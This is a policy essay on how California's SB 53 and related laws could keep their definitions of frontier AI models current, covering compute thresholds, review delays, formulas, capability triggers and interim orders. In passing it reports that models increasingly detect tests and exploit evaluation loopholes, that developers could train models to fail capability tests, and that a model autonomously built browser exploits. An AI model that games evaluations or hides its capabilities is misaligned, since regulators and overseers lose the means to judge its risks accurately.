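In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report to the government, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, the order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could have covered some of the specialised biological tools that state laws miss. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, still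 using 10^26, but had not finalised it by January 2025. The secretary's power to change the definition was flexible but depended on the president's support, and it ended that month when President Trump revoked the order.

| Design | Who can change the scope | What they can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Any definition | No duty to act on the advice |
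| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | "Large developer", including the metrics | Only well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Two compute thresholds | Fixed $100 million cost threshold |
| New York and Illinois | Legislatures | Any definition | Agencies can apparently only interpret the figures |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Threshold, criteria and status of individual models | Parliament or Council can block delegated acts |
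| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Technical conditions for reporting | Any later president could revoke it |

Some Californians have proposed going further through ballot initiatives. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a measure that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission, whose seven appointed members would set the capability threshold for the companies it regulated. The *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), an initiative submitted that January, starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations and would let a commission adjust it by regulation. An independent commission could build expertise, but letting it set the limits of its own authority worsens the accountability problem.

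### Legal certainty for developers

Training a large model takes months, and companies plan for it well in advance. Suppose a developer starts a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in October, confident that it is below the threshold, and an agency lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^25 in December. The company would become a frontier developer in the middle of the run, with duties it had not planned for.

Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a year's notice of any change, or by exempting training that had already begun. But either remedy could leave a dangerous model outside the law for another year. A statute that lets an agency choose any threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 might work better, because any developer planning to exceed 10^25 would know that the law could soon cover it.

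Keeping the power in the Legislature doesn't guarantee certainty either. In December 2026, developers learned that one bill might lower the threshold tenfold and that another might let the state limit their use of computing power for research. An agency that has to stay within a published range is arguably more predictable.

### Limits on delegating legislative power

Courts let legislatures delegate many decisions, but not all. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court explained that legislators must make the fundamental policy decisions themselves and provide safeguards to ensure that others carry them out. It upheld a proposal to tie one city's firefighters' pay to the pay in neighbouring areas, although the city could not control future increases there. The US Supreme Court was similarly permissive about federal power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), when it let the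 Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the list of controlled substances.

California courts would very probably uphold a power to adjust a compute threshold if the law stated the power's aim and listed matters to consider. They would be more likely to strike down a power to decide what counts as a catastrophe, because that is the main policy choice in the law. New York's courts have been stricter in some cases. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking rules because health officials had made policy choices that legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on. A court could likewise strike down rules made by New York's AI office if the office used general rulemaking powers to change which companies the act covered.

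The EU's most attractive safeguard, the legislative veto, would be difficult to copy in the United States. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot give one of its houses a veto over federal agencies' decisions, and state constitutions may impose similar limits on state legislatures. A state could instead delay each regulation for several months to give legislators time to pass a bill overriding it.

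### Industry influence and growth of scope

Agencies often adopt the views of the industries they regulate, because companies have the data, hire former officials and take part in every consultation. SB 1047 would have reserved a seat on its board for the AI industry. Technical decisions also get little press coverage, so a company might find it easier to persuade three officials to raise a threshold than a majority of legislators in public.

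But the history of SB 53 makes it hard to argue that legislatures are better protected from industry influence. Legislators narrowed several definitions and removed the rulemaking power itself while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents. The privacy agency's experience suggests that regulators also yield to pressure. It narrowed its automated decision-making rules in 2025 after complaints from businesses, legislators and Newsom. Industry influence is a serious problem under either arrangement, so it is a weak reason to prefer one over the other. Publishing every submission and a record of every meeting would help in both cases.

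Some people worry that an agency will keep extending the law to more companies. An agency funded by fees has a financial reason to do so, and its officials may expect more blame for missing a dangerous model than for burdening a harmless one. The July draft addressed this worry by barring the Attorney General from extending coverage to smaller developers without a new law.

An agency could also narrow the law's coverage. A governor who disliked AI regulation could appoint officials who raised the threshold to 10^28 operations, which would exempt most or all developers without a vote in the Legislature. A statutory range should therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

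### What AB 1 would change

As Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to more of the process of developing models. It would do so partly by changing definitions:

| Term | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Threshold of 10^25 operations |
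| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Catastrophic risk | Does not list recursive self-improvement | Includes recursive self-improvement |
| Critical safety incident | Mostly requires injury or catastrophic harm | Also covers the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |

The duties attached to these terms would become much heavier. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, frontier developers would have 24 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders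 to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

AB 1 is some evidence that legislatures can keep definitions current, since legislators wrote it without waiting for the Department of Technology's first report. But it is not yet law, and legislators will rarely have a summer of incidents to prompt them when a threshold needs adjusting.

Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill describes no new power for an agency to revise definitions. The emergency orders would still give officials some flexibility by letting them respond to a particular event. But the orders she describes concern critical safety incidents, so they might not cover a danger that falls outside the definition of such an incident.

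The bill may provide the expertise that the Department of Technology lacks. Mowshowitz's outline of the bill includes a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. If legislators gave the center technical staff, it would be better suited than the department to review the scope definitions. They could let it move the compute threshold within a fixed range and designate individual models that fail dangerous-capability tests, with written reasons and a right of appeal. Legislators would still have to vote on changes to the metrics, the casualty and damage figures, and the list of dangerous conduct, but they could require the center to report when the evidence behind them had changed.

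This would be more complicated than the current review, and developers could reasonably ask the center to show it does competent work before it makes binding decisions. Legislators could first make it an adviser, then give it the narrower powers after two or three reports. The heavier duties in AB 1 strengthen the case for both steps, because they make it a more serious mistake to miss a dangerous model or to cover a harmless one.

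## How often to review, and on what evidence

Officials have to gather evidence before anyone can change a definition, and AI keeps changing while they decide what to do with that evidence. On California's current schedule, the first ordinary amendment would take effect 19 months after the Department of Technology stopped accepting public input. Whether that is too slow depends on how fast AI is changing and on which changes affect the definitions.

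### The pace in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, or one every 53 days on average. The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days.

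Some of these records are weak evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 two months later, but the 90% confidence interval for the second score is more than three points wide. The trend over a year or more is better evidence than the number of records.

The latest scores are above that trend. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 at its release on 9 November, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The trend projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval that reached roughly 174. One model can't establish a new trend, and Epoch AI also changed its scoring method that month, though that moved scores by only about a point on average.

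Further evidence of a speed-up comes from the evaluation nonprofit METR, which spent months studying how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. A pseudonymous writer questions this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong that dates from 2024. On this account, OpenAI sped up once in 2024 and Anthropic once in late 2025, perhaps because each had started training reasoning models on a large scale. The frontier as a whole would then be moving somewhat faster, but there would be no reason for it to keep accelerating.

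The cost of using AI is falling even faster than scores are rising. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Over 19 months, that would reduce a cost of $1 million to about $17,000. This matters for catastrophic risk even if no new model comes out, because more people can afford to misuse the existing ones.

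Progress is less impressive on work that computers can't check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Reviewers should therefore be careful about treating index points as a measure of danger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which will make each yearly review more difficult than the last.

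### Nineteen months from evidence to law

The table follows the first review through an ordinary bill. The last column assumes 14 index points a year.

| Stage | Date | Months since input closed | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input closes | 1 June 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Department's report is due | 1 January 2027 | 7 | 8 |
| Legislature passes a bill | Mid-September 2027 | 15.5 | 18 |
| Bill takes effect | 1 January 2028 | 19 | 22 |

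Twenty-two points is about the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. If progress were twice the earlier rate, the difference would be 44 points.

The evidence would keep aging after the amendment took effect. If the next review followed the same schedule, its changes would take effect on 1 January 2029, when the public input behind the existing definition would be 31 months old. Publishing two reports a year would not help much if legislators still passed one bill a year and it still took effect in January.

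Nineteen months is slightly pessimistic, because the department can consider evidence that appeared after the form closed. If it used studies published in December 2026, the delay for them would be a little over a year.

AI can also improve by 22 points without making a definition much worse. The leading models of 2028 will very probably still take more than 10^26 operations to train, so the law will still cover the companies that make them. Smaller models are the problem, because at Tadepalli's rate the compute needed for a given ability falls about fourfold in 19 months. A yearly review cycle therefore seems fast enough to keep the leading developers covered, but too slow to deal with a newly dangerous model below the threshold.

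Legislators could shorten the delay with an urgency statute, which takes effect once the governor signs it and the Secretary of State files it. The bill must include a statement of why the state needs it immediately to protect public peace, health or safety, and it needs the votes of 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. If an urgency bill started on 4 January 2027 and took 83 days, as SB 53's duties for AI developers did, it would take effect in late March. The delay after input closed would then be ten months instead of 19, or about 12 index points instead of 22.

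But fourteen senators could block the bill by withholding their votes, so its supporters might have to accept a weaker definition in exchange for speed. And if legislators took until September to pass it, the urgency clause would save only about three months.

Changing the department's deadline would be easier. If input closed on 1 December and the report came out on 1 June, a bill passed that September would take effect 13 months after input closed. Legislators would have about three months to turn the recommendations into law, which is short but not unrealistic for a change to one number.

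### How periodic reviews have worked elsewhere

American law restricts who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A 2002 act requires federal officials to review the list every two years, but changes to it can take longer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), officials gave notice of one set of changes in 2020, made a further proposal in January 2024 and published final rules on 17 December 2024. The changes, which included removing five agents, took effect on 16 January 2025, more than four years after the first notice.

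Officials did not regard this as a missed deadline. In the Federal Register (2024), the Department of Agriculture explained that the review "was initiated within 2 years" of the end of the previous one. On that reading, officials have to start each review on time but can take as long as they like to finish it. California's law is better on this point because it sets a date for the report, though not for any action afterwards.

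Some of the time was probably well spent. Officials had proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from the tier with the strictest security rules, but decided against it after public comments and further deliberation. The final stage was also faster than California's. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) records that comments on the 2024 proposal closed on 1 April, and the changes took effect nine and a half months later.

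Reviews of air-quality standards have a worse record. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for six common pollutants at least every five years. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the EPA had completed only one review by the first deadline, at the end of 1980, and took another four years to complete two more. By April 2026, reviews for five of the six pollutants were overdue, according to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). The EPA last reviewed the carbon monoxide standard in 2011, so its next review was about ten years late.

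Environmental groups used to sue the EPA when it missed these deadlines. Jenner & Block reports that the groups have stopped because they expect the current administration to reach conclusions they would dislike. A deadline that depends on lawsuits is useful only when someone with the right to sue also wants the review. California's deadline may be even weaker, because SB 53 sets no penalty for a late report and few people would go to court to get advice that legislators can ignore.

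The EPA has also tried to speed up its reviews in a way that could weaken them. In 2018 it announced plans for faster reviews while disbanding a scientific panel that had traditionally advised its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). California's department could similarly meet its deadline every January with a report that contains little analysis.

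The EPA has missed other deadlines too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty* examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Clean Air Act and found that the agency missed 84% of those with fixed dates, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against much environmental regulation, but its finding is consistent with the audit office's much earlier one.

Export controls on computers changed far more often. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five increases in the performance limit, from 2 billion operations a second to 6.5, 12.5, 28, 85 and then 190 billion. This shows that officials can update a technical threshold more than once a year if the law lets them.

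It is less clear that they updated the limit well. It rose 95-fold in two and a half years. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would have become only about three times faster over that period. The original limit may have been much too low, and computer makers had lobbied to raise it. Buyers could also link many ordinary machines together, which made a limit on individual computers less meaningful. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the performance measure.

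In all three fields, the length of the official review cycle is a poor guide to how often the rules changed. Whether an official could act alone and whether someone powerful wanted a change seem to have mattered more. This is a worrying precedent for compute thresholds, because large companies may press for a higher threshold, while most of the people a lower one would protect do not know the threshold exists.

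### Reviews triggered by an incident or a test

A law could require a new review within, say, 60 days of a serious incident or an alarming test result. Newsom did something similar by executive order after the summer's incidents, and the resulting report came out 61 days later. A requirement in the statute would apply even if the governor chose not to act.

A trigger based on incidents would depend on how an incident is defined, however. In the state's view, the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, so a trigger that used the same definition would have missed it. Such a trigger could also miss gradual changes, because a steady fall in the compute needed for a dangerous ability might never produce one event that requires a review.

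Test results could reveal a danger before anyone was hurt. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human input. It did this by studying security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations produced such a result, the department would have good reason to reconsider the threshold at once.

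A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Alarming results should therefore trigger a review, and planned reviews should go ahead even when results are reassuring.

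### Thresholds that adjust by formula

Legislators could also write the expected change into the law. If they divided the compute threshold by 2.5 each year from January 2027, it would be

10^26 ÷ 2.5^t

operations after *t* years. The threshold would fall to 4 × 10^25 in January 2028 and 1.6 × 10^25 in January 2029. Developers would know the figure years in advance, and nobody would need to pass a bill.

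If legislators chose the wrong rate, the formula would set the threshold too high or too low. If training became ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, an ability that had needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^24 by January 2029, and the threshold would be 16 times too high to cover it. At the lowest rate in Tadepalli's range, the same ability would still need about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would be lower than necessary by a factor of 2.7. The formula would also need a floor, because after ten years the threshold would fall to about 10^22 operations and cover many harmless models.

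Formulas for updating thresholds work best when they use a reliable official statistic. Each year, the Federal Trade Commission uses changes in gross national product to adjust the size of merger that companies must report, and the main threshold has risen from $50 million to more than $126 million. A similar rule would suit SB 53's revenue and damage figures, but no official statistic exists for the efficiency of AI training.

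Epoch AI's index has drawbacks as a substitute. A law could use it to cover every model within 14 points of the highest score, which is about a year of progress at the earlier trend. With the record at 174, the boundary would be 160. But the confidence intervals for recent leading models are about six points wide, so a model that scored 160 could easily belong on either side. The law would also depend on a private organisation's choice of benchmarks, and developers would have a reason to make their models score badly on them.

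### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes new duties when a model, or AI development as a whole, reaches a specified level of capability. Legislators don't have to amend the definition, because it already refers to the capability they are worried about. The difficulty is deciding when that level has been reached.

Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thought the company had already crossed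 it.

METR had unusually good access to the company, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values well below and well above the twofold threshold. The second condition is also open to dispute, because AI may not have caused the acceleration if Anthropic sped up mainly by adopting a new training method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

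If a legal trigger had the same wording, companies and regulators could argue for months about whether it applied. A narrower trigger, such as a model completing a named set of attacks on a test network in at least three of ten attempts, would be easier to verify. It would also be easier to evade, since a developer could train a model to fail those attacks. An independent evaluator could make this harder by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

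### Interim orders

A law could let an agency change a definition temporarily while legislators consider a permanent change. For example, in November 2021, federal health officials added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 to the pathogen list without waiting for the regular review to finish. Their rule took effect immediately, and they invited comments afterwards.

California's existing procedure for emergency regulations might suit this purpose. An emergency regulation normally lasts 180 days, and an agency can renew it twice for up to 90 days each time. Suppose tests in March 2027 showed that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could give expert help with a pathogen. If the Legislature had given an agency the necessary power, an emergency regulation could cover the model for almost a year, long enough for an ordinary bill to pass in September and take effect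 in January 2028. The European Commission has a similar power to act on an alert from its scientific panel, though its designations need not be temporary.

Temporary measures often last longer than planned. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration placed a class of fentanyl-like drugs under the strictest federal controls for two years. Congress repeatedly extended the order, then made the controls permanent in July 2025. A strict limit on renewals would prevent this, but a dangerous model covered only by a temporary measure would then fall outside the law if legislators did nothing.

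An agency could also act on a false alarm. If the evidence against a model came from one badly designed test, its developer might spend months complying with duties that should never have applied. The power should therefore cover only individual models or narrow groups of them, and the agency should have to publish its reasons. A developer could then challenge the evidence without reopening the definition for everyone else.

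### Expiry dates

Legislators could instead give each definition an expiry date. If the compute threshold lapsed at the end of 2028, they would have to vote on it by then, whereas now they can ignore the department's reports indefinitely.

The danger is that legislators would fail to agree on renewal and the whole law would lapse. Something similar happened in July 2023, when Congress did not renew the legal authority for the federal programme that protects high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, and inspections stopped. Opponents of a law can also demand concessions in return for renewing it.

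A better version would specify what happens if nobody votes. For example, the threshold could fall automatically from 10^26 to 10^25 operations at the end of 2028 unless legislators chose another number. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would have to persuade the Legislature to act, and if legislators deadlocked, the law would cover more models instead of none. This is arguably the best design for getting legislators' attention, but it would not address a danger that appeared in 2027, before the deadline.

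### What the Department of Technology may see

Any of these designs requires good evidence. SB 53 produces a fair amount, but most of it goes to agencies other than the California Department of Technology. The department's own page directs developers to the Cybersecurity Integration Center to submit incident reports or summaries of risks from internal use.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What the department may see |
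|---|---|---|
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Full reports if officials choose to share them, and a yearly summary |
| Developers' summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No express right or sharing power |
| Whistleblower reports to the state | Attorney General | Full reports if officials choose to share them, and a yearly summary |
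| Risk frameworks and transparency reports | The public | Published versions, which may have redactions |
| Independent evaluations | Evaluators and developers | Whatever they publish |
| Records of training compute and research spending | Developers | Whatever they disclose |

The statute's section on incidents, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send incident and whistleblower reports to "appropriate state agencies". The department presumably qualifies when it is reviewing the law's definitions. But officials don't have to share anything, and they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they do.

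That rule doesn't mention developers' summaries of risk from internal use, although the next subsection does when it exempts reports from public records requests. The omission may be deliberate, since SB 53 elsewhere requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to people with a specific need to know. The department's reviewers arguably have such a need. But the summaries may contain the earliest warnings about a new model, so it would be better if the statute specified whether reviewers may see them.

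The yearly summaries are a poor substitute for full reports. The Office of Emergency Services must anonymise and aggregate its information, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Attorney General's summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity, according to Public.Law. A summary that reports three incidents without describing the models involved won't help anyone choose between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 operations. Moving the summaries' deadline from January to October would at least let the department read them before it reports.

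Even with full access, the department would lack some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations. That decision depends on what models below the threshold can do, but SB 53's mandatory reports mostly concern models above it. Whistleblowers could sometimes help, because the rules that protect them also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. Otherwise the department would have to rely on voluntary reports and independent tests such as the Firefox experiment.

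The department could fill much of this gap by commissioning annual tests of the ten most capable models it can find below the threshold. Open-weight models would be easy to include because testers can run them without the developer's cooperation. The department would also benefit from a confidential way to collect compute figures, which its public form did not offer.

### The costs of frequent change

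A minor correction to a definition may not be worth making, because every new definition makes companies check again whether the law covers them, and some will have to change their contracts, training plans and security. Suppose an amendment costs each of 30 companies $200,000, or $6 million in total. Reducing the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point would be worth $10 million and justify that cost, but reducing it by a tenth of a point would be worth only $1 million. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody can measure such small changes in risk.

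Frequent changes also make the evidence harder to interpret. If the Office of Emergency Services counted four incidents in 2027 and nine in 2028, and a new definition had doubled the number of companies that had to report in between, legislators could not easily tell whether AI had become more dangerous. California's law would also differ more from New York's and Illinois's with each amendment those states did not copy, and companies would have to keep track of three sets of rules.

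The department might also react to noise. Several records on Epoch AI's index are well within the margin of error, and estimates of training efficiency differ greatly. A reviewer who lowered the threshold after one striking study might have to raise it the next year.

These are good arguments against changing the definitions every time a better model comes out. They are weaker arguments against reviewing the evidence often, because a review can end with a recommendation to do nothing. They also hardly apply to an interim order about one dangerous model, which doesn't change other companies' duties.

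The department could avoid most minor changes by recommending a new compute threshold only when its best estimate differed from the current figure by at least a factor of three. If training became 2.5 times as efficient each year, the department would leave the threshold unchanged at the first annual review and recommend lowering it to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at the second. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the department would recommend a change at the first review.
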